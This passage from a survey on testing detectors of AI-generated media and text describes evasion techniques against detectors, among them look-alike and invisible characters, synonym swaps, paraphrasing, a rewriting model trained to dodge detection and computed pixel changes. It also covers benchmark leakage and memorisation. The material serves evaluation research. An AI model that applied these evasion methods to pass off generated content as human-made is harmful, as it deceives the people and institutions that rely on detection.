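Some detectors could not process every file. A video detector may, for instance, need a face in a certain number of frames or reject files above a certain length. Chandra and colleagues left such files out of that detector's score. If a detector fails to run on 20 of 100 videos and is right about 64 of the other 80, its reported accuracy is 80%, but a user who submitted all 100 would have got only 64 correct answers. Excluding files also means that two detectors may have been scored on somewhat different sets.

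### Chameleon and images that people took for photographs

Yan, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the Chameleon test set in *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*. They began with more than 150,000 AI-generated images from ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib, where users post images they have often spent a long time adjusting by hand. The researchers used the same search words to find real photographs on Unsplash, a site for free high-quality pictures.

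Two people then looked at each AI-generated image without being told its origin and judged whether a camera could have taken it. The researchers kept an image only if both thought it was real. The final set has 11,170 fakes and 14,863 photographs.

Chameleon's fakes are a hard subset chosen because they fool people, so the set can't show whether detectors are better than people. Most of these images were also not passed off as real, since their makers posted them on AI art sites.

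Yan and colleagues tested existing detectors and one of their own, AIDE. These results are for versions trained on GenImage, a standard collection of images from eight generators:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Photographs recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "real" | 0% | 100% | 57.1% |
| PatchCraft | 1.4% | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| CNNSpot | 9.9% | 99.3% | 60.9% |
| UnivFD | 85.5% | 41.6% | 60.4% |
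| AIDE | 26.8% | 95.1% | 65.8% |

Most detectors labeled nearly all of the fakes as photographs. UnivFD (called UFD above) instead labeled most photographs as fake, yet its overall accuracy is almost the same as CNNSpot's. Always answering "real" would be right 57.1% of the time, and some of the detectors did worse. Yan and colleagues compare the scores with a lower baseline, random guessing at about 50%.

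*MiraGe* (2025) describes a later detector with more than 90% accuracy on GenImage and 69.06% on Chameleon. The Chameleon score is only three points higher than AIDE's, and 12 points higher than always answering "real" would score.

All of Chameleon's photographs come from one site and its fakes from three others, so differences in editing style or file handling between the sites might reveal the label. This matters little for a detector trained on other data, but a detector trained on Chameleon itself could use those differences as a shortcut.

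### NTIRE 2026 and its 42 generators

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*. Despite the words "in the Wild" in the title, the organisers made the fakes themselves. They took 108,750 real images from large web collections and produced 185,750 fakes with 42 image generators released between 2022 and 2026.

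This gave them control that nobody has over collected material. They based the prompts on descriptions of the real images, so both classes have similar subjects. They also matched the fakes to the real images in resolution, shape and JPEG compression, so a detector could not simply learn that fakes are square or that photographs are more compressed.

The official training data included images from only 20 openly available generators. The organisers kept most of the strongest open models, and the commercial ones, for validation and testing, so the challenge also tests transfer between generators. They distorted half of the test images with one to five random changes each. The challenge used 36 kinds of change in all, including blur, noise, compression and a few deliberate attacks.

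Of 511 registered participants, 20 teams submitted valid solutions. These are average AUROCs over the two final test sets:

| Final rank and team | Undistorted images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. MICV | 0.9974 | 0.9723 |
| 2. Ant International | 0.9972 | 0.9721 |
| 3. TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.9786 | 0.9251 |
| 9. Shallow Real | 0.9953 | 0.8336 |

Shallow Real came ninth in the ranking, which was based on the distorted images, but would have come third on the undistorted ones. A detector can thus be almost perfect on clean files from new generators but much worse after the kind of processing that images undergo online.

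The winning scores are still poor evidence of how well detectors handle fakes in circulation. The test fakes had not gone through the selection and manual editing that make Chameleon's images convincing. Teams could also add their own training data, and the winner, MICV, used millions of images, including outputs of commercial generators such as Seedream and Nano Banana Pro. The test set included images from the same two product lines, so these generators were more familiar to MICV than the official training data would suggest. Two other leading teams trained on Chameleon, so it cannot serve as a held-out test for their detectors.

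Random distortions also don't cover everything that happens to a picture as it spreads. People print pictures and photograph screens, which creates a new digital file. Jia and colleagues list results on RRDataset, which includes such re-digitised images. The detector DRCT was 89.6% accurate on the whole dataset but 64.3% on the re-digitised part.

### How far the gap has closed

Later detectors do much better on Deepfake-Eval-2024 than the first open-source ones. The audio column below gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Lower is better, and chance is 50%.

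| Kind of detector | Images (AUROC) | Video (AUROC) | Audio (equal error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original open-source detector | 0.56 | 0.63 | 43.0% |
| Best commercial detector of December 2024 | 0.90 | 0.79 | not given |
| Open-source, trained on 60% of the benchmark | 0.89 | 0.82 | 15.4% |
| Later detector, not trained on the benchmark | 0.915 | 0.822 | 25.8% |

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the last audio result in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*. They trained speech models on 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of synthetic or processed speech, in more than 100 languages. Their 25.8% is the best result from 14 versions on this benchmark, so it makes the approach look slightly better than it is.

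Ge and colleagues' best result on In-the-Wild, another set of circulating audio fakes, was an error of 1.23%, so material from circulation isn't necessarily hard for a detector. In-the-Wild dates from 2022 and contains only English. They think Deepfake-Eval-2024 is harder because it is more recent and has more varied background noise.

Access to recent examples seems to make a large difference. *Can External Sources Help the Knowledge Cut-off Issues in Audio Deepfake Detection?* (2025) describes a detector that compares each new clip with labelled clips from the benchmark's training portion, without retraining. Its error was about 15% on four-second clips and 12% on clips of 30 seconds or more. These results are close to those from fine-tuning, which also requires labelled examples from the same collection.

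The last image and video results come from *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, in which Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the product of their own company, BitMind. The product's image score is statistically level with that of the best commercial detector of December 2024, although BitMind's version dates from April 2026, 16 months later. The product's basic design comes from a competition that scores entrants partly on public benchmarks, so it may do better on those benchmarks than on entirely new material.

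Still, Miyachi and Uys report their product's weaknesses. With false alarms held at 1%, it caught only 24% of the fake videos, despite an AUROC of 0.822. If one video in a hundred were fake, about four out of five alarms would be false. They also cite an independent audit that included their product and found low recall. More generally, *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024 is markedly below vendors' marketing claims.

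Open-source image detectors have nearly caught up with the best commercial detector of 2024, if they can train on similar material. Video detectors are further behind. General AI-generated video and face fakes circulate together, but *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) found that detectors that do well on general AI-generated video had an AUROC of only around 0.5 on face fakes.

The fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are also about two years old. In another of its own tests, BitMind compared two versions of its detector on images from generators that were missing from the older version's training data. The older version had an AUROC of 0.842 and the newer one had 0.902. BitMind sells frequent updates, so it has an interest in this result, but the gains from fine-tuning support it. A detector released in 2026 has had time to learn from the fakes of 2024, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it can recognise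 the fakes now in circulation.

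## Test sets that include attempts at evasion

Most people who spread fakes want to deceive other people. Evasion targets a classifier. Someone alters an input so that the classifier gives the wrong answer, while the input keeps its function or meaning. A student might reword a machine-written essay to get it past a detector, for example. Researchers test for evasion in three ways:

- With a fixed list of alterations, such as misspellings and synonyms, they apply every alteration to every item in the test set.
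- With stored examples, they alter inputs to fool one group of models, save the results and use them to test other models.
- In an adaptive evaluation, they design the alterations against the particular system under test.

Fixed lists and stored examples are easy to reuse because every new detector can run on the same files. The malware that escaped antivirus products is also a stored set, though criminals made the files. In an adaptive evaluation, skilled attackers have to start again for each detector, and they need access to its internals or at least its outputs. This kind of evaluation comes closest to what a determined opponent would do.

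### RAID, a fixed list for machine-written text

For *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected up to about 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains, including news, poetry, recipes and Reddit posts. They used eleven language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to generate counterparts to each document under several settings for choosing the next word. They then applied 11 kinds of alteration: British spelling, misspellings, shuffled digits, deleted articles, swapped upper and lower case, extra paragraph breaks, extra spaces, invisible characters, look-alike characters, synonyms and paraphrase. The resulting set contains about 6.3 million texts. The researchers assumed an attacker who has one attempt and knows nothing about the detector.

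Dugan and colleagues measured each detector's TPR at 5% FPR, counting machine-written texts as positives. They tested 12 existing detectors and trained none of them on RAID. The FPR of one detector, ZeroGPT, never fell below 16.9%.

These are the results for four of the others. The last two columns cover six alterations: paraphrase, synonyms, misspellings, look-alike characters, extra spaces and deleted articles.

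| Detector | Unaltered | Synonyms | Look-alike characters | Average of six | Lowest of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.5% | 9.3% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 43.5% | 37.7% | 64.0% | 37.7% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.5% | 59.3% | 66.3% | 59.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 63.9% | 61.0% |

Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, detected about half as many texts when letters were replaced with look-alike characters, and only slightly more than that when words were replaced with synonyms. Originality, a commercial product, missed almost all texts with look-alike characters but detected more texts after synonym replacement than before. Dugan and colleagues found a similar improvement in a detector trained on GPT-2 output, and suggest that the alteration had made the texts more like its training data.

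Generated text can also be hard to detect even when no one has altered it. A setting that discourages the language model from repeating itself lowered detection accuracy by up to 38 points.

### Counting an item only if it survives every alteration

An average over alterations can hide how easily an attacker could succeed. Let T be the list of alterations, with "no change" as one of them, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the classifier *f* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average accuracy is

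(1/n) Σᵢ (1/|T|) Σ_{t∈T} 1[f(t(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

A stricter score counts an item only if the classifier gets every version of it right:

(1/n) Σᵢ min_{t∈T} 1[f(t(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

Suppose a classifier gets 100 unaltered items right, and each of three alterations makes it fail on ten of them. The stricter score depends on how much the failures overlap:

| Failures under the three alterations | Average over altered versions | Right under all three |
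|---|---|---|
| The same ten items each time | 90% | 90% |
| Independent of one another | 90% | about 73% |
| Thirty different items | 90% | 70% |

The right way to summarize a detector's results depends on the attacker. The average across alterations suits an attacker who picks one blindly. An attacker who knows the detector's weaknesses will use the alteration that works best overall, and one who can check each text against the detector first can try them all. RAID's assumptions fit the first kind of attacker, against whom Originality is the best of the four detectors, catching an average of 72.9% of texts. But the share of texts that Originality catches whichever alteration is used is at most 9.3%, because that is its detection rate on look-alike characters alone. For GPTZero, the limit is 61.0%.

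Even the stricter score is only an upper bound on robustness. Let A be every alteration that an attacker could make and would accept. If the list T is only a part of A, then for every item the minimum over A is at most the minimum over T:

robustness to A ≤ accuracy over all alterations in T

Even a combination of two listed alterations falls outside the list, so a high score doesn't show how the detector would handle alterations that weren't tested. A low score proves that a weakness exists, unless the list includes alterations that an attacker would not accept, such as shuffling digits, which can ruin a recipe.

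### Altering the human texts as well

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, object that researchers usually compare altered machine text with unaltered human text. Honest writers also run their work through grammar checkers and change its formatting. RAID contains altered versions of its human documents, so Shill and Nandi could compare like with like. If H and M are the detector's scores for unaltered human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ are its scores after alteration *a*, the two measures are

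one-sided AUROC = AUROC(H, Mₐ)

two-sided AUROC = AUROC(Hₐ, Mₐ)

One of the nine detectors scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. Its AUROC was 0.752 on unaltered texts and seemed to improve to 0.996 when only the machine texts contained invisible characters. But the detector was reacting to the characters, regardless of who had written the text. When the human texts contained them too, the AUROC was 0.576, and a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts flagged 98% of the altered ones.

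Of 99 combinations of detector and alteration on RAID, 22 showed a one-sided gain, none showed a two-sided gain, and 39 showed a significant loss. The 98% shows that a detector can get a higher AUROC on altered text without being any better at telling who wrote it. It is not an estimate of how often detectors accuse innocent people, because honest writers rarely hand in texts full of invisible characters.

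The choice of measure matters even in a one-sided test. Paraphrasing raised Binoculars' one-sided AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935, but the share of machine texts it detected at a 1% false positive rate fell from 74% to 68%.

Some of the most damaging alterations are also the easiest to undo. When Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters and replaced look-alike characters with ordinary letters, the detectors recovered most or all of their performance. They found no similar fix for synonym substitution, which cut Binoculars' detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 74% to 30%.

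### High scores from detectors that know the list

RAID scores rose quickly once developers could train on the benchmark. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which nine teams entered 23 detectors. The two best teams caught 99.3% of unaltered machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, and 97.7% when the test included alterations. Binoculars caught 79.0% of the unaltered texts.

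The training data covered every domain, language model and kind of alteration in the hidden test set, and the teams had the code for the alterations. The test is therefore in-distribution for detectors trained on RAID, despite the alterations. The organisers wanted to know whether one detector could handle many known sources at once, and they found that it could.

In October 2026, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, reported that the best system with publicly available weights, MELD, caught 99.78% at 5% FPR. They also ran the public systems on other collections, using one threshold fixed in advance, and measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on human and machine texts:

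| System | RAID, TPR at 5% FPR | HC3-SI, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MELD | 99.8% | 66.9% |
| DeBERTa-ConPara | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| ADAL | 96.3% | 44.9% |
| TMR | 95.8% | 55.9% |

On HC3-SI, two systems that do very well on RAID score close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. Part of the drop may come from the fixed threshold, because RAID's official scoring sets a separate threshold for each domain using that domain's human texts. Mady and colleagues trained their own detector, DeBERTa-ConPara, on other parts of the collection that includes HC3-SI, so its lead there is not a fair comparison.

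They also found that training on more RAID data could make a detector slightly worse on other data. With about six times as much RAID data, TPR at 1% FPR fell by 3.4 points on MAGE, another collection, and rose by 0.55 points on RAID. The gain on RAID is too small to interpret, since three runs that differed only in random seed spanned 10.7 points. RAID's hidden test set has only 200 different human documents per domain, so a few high-scoring ones largely determine the threshold for a 1% FPR.

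A single cleaning step can account for a large part of a RAID score. At a 1% false positive rate, a version of the detector trained on cleaned text but tested on raw text caught 1.1% of the texts with invisible characters. The best version, trained on raw text and tested on cleaned text, caught 97.0%. Cleaning the test inputs made almost no difference on the other collections, which don't contain such characters.

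### RAID for images, a stored set

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built an unrelated benchmark, also called *RAID*, for detectors of AI-generated images. They started with 4,800 photographs and 19,200 images from four generators. They then computed small pixel changes to mislead seven detectors at once, using three methods at three strengths, and saved all 216,000 altered images. At the three strengths, any colour value could change by at most 8, 16 or 32 steps on a scale of 255. The researchers don't claim the changes are invisible, and at 16 steps or more the altered images differ measurably from the originals.

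They altered the photographs as well as the generated images, so an AUROC can fall below 0.5, meaning the detector tends to rank photographs as more likely to be fake than generated images. Someone who only wants to pass off fakes as real would not alter other people's photographs, so the AUROC would probably fall less then.

These are the results at 16 steps. The first two rows come from separate experiments on the seven detectors, and the last uses the stored images.

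| Target of the changes | Detectors tested | AUROC afterwards | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested detector itself | the seven | 0.00–0.05 | 93.7–100% |
| The other six detectors | the seven | 0.02–0.36 | 54.7–97.6% |
| All seven detectors | nine others | 0.15–0.75 | 12.6–81.1% |

The first row is an adaptive evaluation, and its difference from the second row shows how much a test made by attacking other models can overstate robustness. The most resistant detector had an AUROC of 0.36 when Eddoubi and colleagues attacked the other six, and 0.00 when they attacked it directly.

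Results for the nine outside detectors were mixed. OmniAID's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and DDA's from 0.93 to 0.34. Three others lost only 12.6% to 14.7% of their AUROC, about as much as the original seven lost to random noise of the same maximum size (10% to 16% on average). The losses of these three may therefore have little to do with evasion. Testing the nine detectors on random noise would help settle this.

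A detector can also pass the test because it works differently from the seven reference detectors, several of which use CLIP. Image changes computed against one CLIP-based detector worked well on the other CLIP-based ones, but lowered the AUROC of two detectors with a different design by at most 5.5%. Because the stored images depend on the seven reference detectors, they can misrank new detectors in the same way a hard subset can. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore describe a good result as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

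They also tried two commercial products on 50 altered images. Sightengine recognised 33 of the originals as generated but none of the altered versions. Hive recognised 30 of the originals and 22 of the altered versions.

The main advantage of a stored set is that it saves computing time. The researchers spent up to 18 hours on four A100s, processors used for training AI models, to retrain each detector that needed it, then eight hours on one A100 to compute the changes. Testing a new detector on the stored set takes less than an hour and requires no access to the detector's internals.

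### Kinds of alteration absent from training

A classifier trained on a list of alterations may have learned to handle only those. Testers can check this by leaving whole kinds of alteration out of training and testing on them, much as WILDS does with whole hospitals.

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) introduced an early score of this sort for image classifiers, called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR). The tester chooses a kind of distortion that was absent from the model's training, such as warping or artificial fog, and attacks the model at several strengths ε₁, …, ε_K. The score compares the model with another one trained on that distortion:

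UAR = 100 × Σₖ Acc(εₖ) / Σₖ Acc*(εₖ)

Acc is the accuracy of the model under test and Acc* is that of the specially trained model. If they average 22% and 55% over the strengths, the UAR is 40. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as the specially trained one. Its accuracy may still be low, because if the specially trained model averages only 20%, a model with a UAR of 100 also averages 20%.

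UAR is also an adaptive test, since the tester optimises each distorted image against the model. Only the kind of distortion is new to the model. OpenAI found that training against one kind of distortion could make a model less robust to another. It also warned that testing too narrow a range of distortion strengths could change which model appears more robust.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, extended the idea to changes in the images themselves. They evaluated 706 classifiers, nearly all of which had been through training against small pixel changes. One part of the benchmark uses a familiar attack on unfamiliar images, with 23 shifts that include blur, fog and pictures from other collections. The other part uses familiar images and six unfamiliar attacks. In both parts, robustness means accuracy on attacked images. The scores are

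R_images = (mean over corruptions + mean over other collections) / 2

R_attacks = mean over the six attacks

and the overall score is the average of the two. Compared with familiar images under a familiar attack, robustness fell by an average of 18 to 27 points on unfamiliar images and 18 to 42 points under unfamiliar attacks, depending on the dataset and the kind of training.

Some models' rankings changed sharply. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the model with the highest ordinary robustness, 70.8%, scored 44.5% on unfamiliar images and 35.8% under unfamiliar attacks. Another model ranked only 70th in ordinary robustness, at 53.8%, but third overall because it still scored 46.2% under unfamiliar attacks.

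Coping with natural shift did not protect a classifier from evasion. One model trained to handle corrupted pictures classified 83.5% of unfamiliar images correctly, but only 0.5% after Li and colleagues altered the images to fool it.

The overall score has two weaknesses as a guide to how a classifier would perform against an opponent. It is an average over the six attacks, so the share of images classified correctly under all six could be much lower. It also doesn't cover unfamiliar images combined with unfamiliar attacks, although a deployed classifier may well face both.

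### Whether fixed tests measure progress

Publishing a list of alterations lets developers prepare for those alterations specifically. When Dugan and colleagues released the text benchmark in 2024, they expected this to happen and to make reported accuracies too high again. They hoped that a hidden test set and regular new versions would limit the problem. A hidden test set keeps developers from training on the test texts, but they can still train on the same kinds of alteration.

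Attackers can use methods that a test set doesn't include. Shill and Nandi cite work by Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), who trained a rewriting model to evade detection and reduced the average share of machine texts caught to 0.1% at a 1% false positive rate. Binoculars still caught 68% of RAID's paraphrased texts at the same false positive rate. The figures come from different experiments, but the gap is so large that a detector's success against a standard paraphraser is poor evidence that it would succeed against one built for evasion.

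In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that after a decade of work even robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved, and that many researchers still test their defences too weakly. They think language models make these problems worse, because an attacker can type anything and people still find better attacks than automated methods do. Companies also update their models without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a few months later.

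The main argument for fixed tests is that they allow comparison. Two detectors tested on RAID receive the same texts, whereas an adaptive score also depends on the attackers' skill and effort. If one team attacks detector A for a month and another attacks detector B for an afternoon, a better score for B is little evidence that B is more robust. A failed attack may just be a weak one, so adaptive scores, like fixed ones, are upper bounds on robustness, though usually tighter.

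Rando and colleagues accept part of this argument. They defend the old problem of small pixel changes because its clear limits let researchers compare methods, even though passing such a test was never sufficient for security. They recommend well-defined problems like this one for scientific work, and direct demonstrations of attacks for exposing real dangers.

However, results can be compared even if the examples change, as long as the limit on the attacker is fixed. Testers can agree that no colour value may change by more than eight steps, then search for the worst change to each image within that limit. Such a limit is harder to agree on for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while changing many may leave it intact. Fixed lists of examples are therefore more useful for text than for images, despite their faults.

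A higher score on a fixed list can reflect real but limited progress. Invisible characters once defeated some detectors almost completely, but a simple cleaning step now stops them, so attackers need a method that takes more effort. However, the rise in the best RAID score from 85.0% on unaltered text in 2024 to 99.78% in 2026 greatly overstates how much harder detectors have become to evade. The 2024 tests deliberately used detectors that the researchers had not trained on RAID, while later developers could train on its domains, language models and alterations.

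## Keeping a held-out set unseen

A held-out set can become less reliable in two ways. Its items can enter a model's training data, so that the model partly remembers the answers. Developers can also choose among models by their scores on the set, which favours models that did well on those particular items by chance. Keeping the items secret helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't prevent selection, because developers need only the scores.

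### How much selection inflates a score

When 100 models that each have a true accuracy of 90% are tested on 1,000 items, each score has a standard error of 0.95 points. If the models make their errors independently, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard errors above 90% on average. The top-scoring model therefore appears about 2.4 points better than it is, and would score about 90% on new items.

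Choosing the best of ten models would add about 1.5 points, and choosing the best of a thousand about 3. The gain is much smaller with a larger test set. With 10,000 items, choosing the best of 100 models would add only about 0.75 points.

Real models share many of their errors, which also reduces the inflation. If any two models' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the 2.4 points shrink to 1.2, because luck that affects all models alike gives none of them an advantage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are very similar, and that this lets researchers reuse a test set for longer.

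However, developers rarely make just one choice using a held-out set. If they keep every small change that raises the score and build on it, they accumulate changes that helped only by chance, which can inflate the score much more than a single choice would. Tuning on a target domain is a version of the same mistake.

A statistical correction can remove some of the inflation from a winning score, but it can't identify the better of two similar models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) illustrates this with two simulated models that solve 50.0% and 50.5% of tasks in the long run. On a test with 500 tasks, the better one would get the higher score only about 55% of the time.

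Selection can inflate scores even without a fixed test set. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two language models' answers and vote for the answer they prefer. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale. Experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting several versions gives an advantage, even if they are identical or nearly identical.

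### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this reuse had inflated the scores. They built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took Flickr pictures uploaded in a similar period, asked crowdworkers to select those that showed a given class, and sampled ten for each of the 1,000 classes.

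Let A be accuracy, S and S′ the old and new test sets, and D and D′ the distributions they come from. The drop then has three parts:

A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′)

The first part is the inflation from reusing the old set, the second is the difference between the two sources, and the third is random sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 new pictures, the sampling error is at most about one point.

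Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model on the old set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, and the scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point of accuracy that later models gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new set. If those gains had come from luck on the old pictures, they would have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues got a similar result for the small images of CIFAR-10, where each point gained on the old set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one. They concluded that reuse of the old test sets was an unlikely cause of the drops in accuracy, though they could not rule out that it had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

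Choosing the model with the highest score could not by itself have caused such a large drop on ImageNet. The old set has 50,000 images, so choosing the top scorer among 1,000 equally good models with 80% accuracy and independent errors would inflate its measured accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

### Whether the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues thought the new pictures were slightly harder. They measured each picture's selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who selected it as an example of its class. They built three test sets from the same pool. The old pictures had an average selection frequency of 71%.

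| Rule for choosing new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the old set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most frequently selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The drop on ImageNetV2, in the first row, is puzzling because matching should have made the two sets about equally difficult. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the drop to noise in the matching. Only about ten crowdworkers had judged each picture, so some of the many poor examples in the new pool got a high selection frequency by luck. Fewer of the old pictures reached the same frequency by luck, because they had already passed a filter when ImageNet was built.

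Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 crowdworkers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference explained 8.1 points of an 11.7-point drop, leaving 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original judgements per picture, the extra noise increased the drop from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

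In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five trained people on both sets. They were equally accurate on the old and new pictures, while every model did worse on the new ones. The new pictures could still be harder, even though the trained people did equally well on them. For example, a hurried crowdworker may pass over an unusual picture of a throne that a trained person recognises after a closer look. Such a picture would have a low selection frequency and could also be hard for a model.

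The dispute is about how to describe the models' weakness, and it gives little reason for renewed suspicion about reuse. By Engstrom and colleagues' estimate, reuse could explain at most the remaining 3.6 points or so, and other differences between the two sets may explain some of those.

A new test set built by a benchmark's original procedure can't reveal every way in which models overfit the benchmark. *Are we done with ImageNet?* collected more careful labels for the original images and found that the gains of recent classifiers were substantially smaller with these labels. Those classifiers may have learned quirks of the original labelling procedure, and a new test set labelled the same way would share many of them.

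### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook and its partners ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge from December 2019 to March 2020. Teams could check their detectors against a public leaderboard, but a hidden set decided the prizes. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) gives an accuracy of 82.56% for the top model on the public set and 65.18% for the winner on the hidden set. (Another Meta AI page, *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020), calls the same two figures average precision.)

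The 17-point difference is between two different detectors, so it doesn't measure how much any one model dropped. Selim Seferbekov's winning model had ranked fourth on the public set, and the next four had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. Selection among more than 35,000 submitted models probably inflated some of the public scores.

But the hidden set also had different content. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) explains that the public set's 4,000 clips all came from footage of paid actors that the organisers had commissioned. Half of the hidden set's 10,000 clips came from the internet.

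The paper reports the winners' log loss separately for the two halves of the hidden set. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% gets 0.69.

| Final rank and team | Clips made for the challenge | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| 2. WM | 0.179 | 0.681 |
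| 3. NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4. Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5. The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 |

The teams had seen neither half, so overfitting to the public set can't easily explain why the same detectors did well on the commissioned half and badly on the internet clips. Even the commissioned half included new alterations, such as a dog-face filter, and people who appeared in none of the earlier data. The difference in results points to a distribution shift. The detectors had still learned something useful, since the best AUROC on the internet clips was 0.734.

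New content can also change a ranking. On the commissioned clips alone, NTechLab would have come first of these five and the winner fourth. Comparing each team's public score with its score on the commissioned half of the hidden set would measure overfitting better, although the new alterations would still make that half somewhat harder.

### Exposure and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after experts removed tasks they considered faulty.

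OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a new audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original fix, such as a function name missing from the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

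These percentages don't apply to the whole set, because faulty items are overrepresented among a good model's failures. About 82 tasks in the audit were faulty, or 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a solver relying only on skill could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the tasks in training. It gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. This is good evidence of exposure, since another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the clearest cases. It doesn't show how much memorization raised any model's score.

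The two faults make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A skilled programmer without that memory would probably fail. Near the top of the scale, a better score may therefore reflect more exposure rather than more skill.

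OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Because OpenAI builds some of the models that the benchmark ranks, independent confirmation is useful. Epoch AI also rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### GSM1k, a freshly written parallel set

Asking a model to recite test items can show that some have leaked. Testing it on new items of the same kind gives a better idea of how much its score depends on the leaked ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. The researchers discarded any problem on which a second person got a different answer from the writer, then removed more to match the size of the numerical answers in GSM8K. The final set, GSM1k,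 has 1,205 problems.

Several checks compared the new problems with GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K's release scored about the same on both sets.

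Some models, including members of the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. If two tests have about 1,200 problems each and a model gets 80% right, the difference between its scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. An 8-point drop is therefore hard to explain by chance, but a 2-point drop could easily be due to chance. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that these models had memorised some of the problems, although the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

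The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop on the new problems. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only the largest from leaks. The lack of a drop therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark hasn't leaked.

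Memorisation also didn't mean that a model had no skill. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

### What each protection gives up

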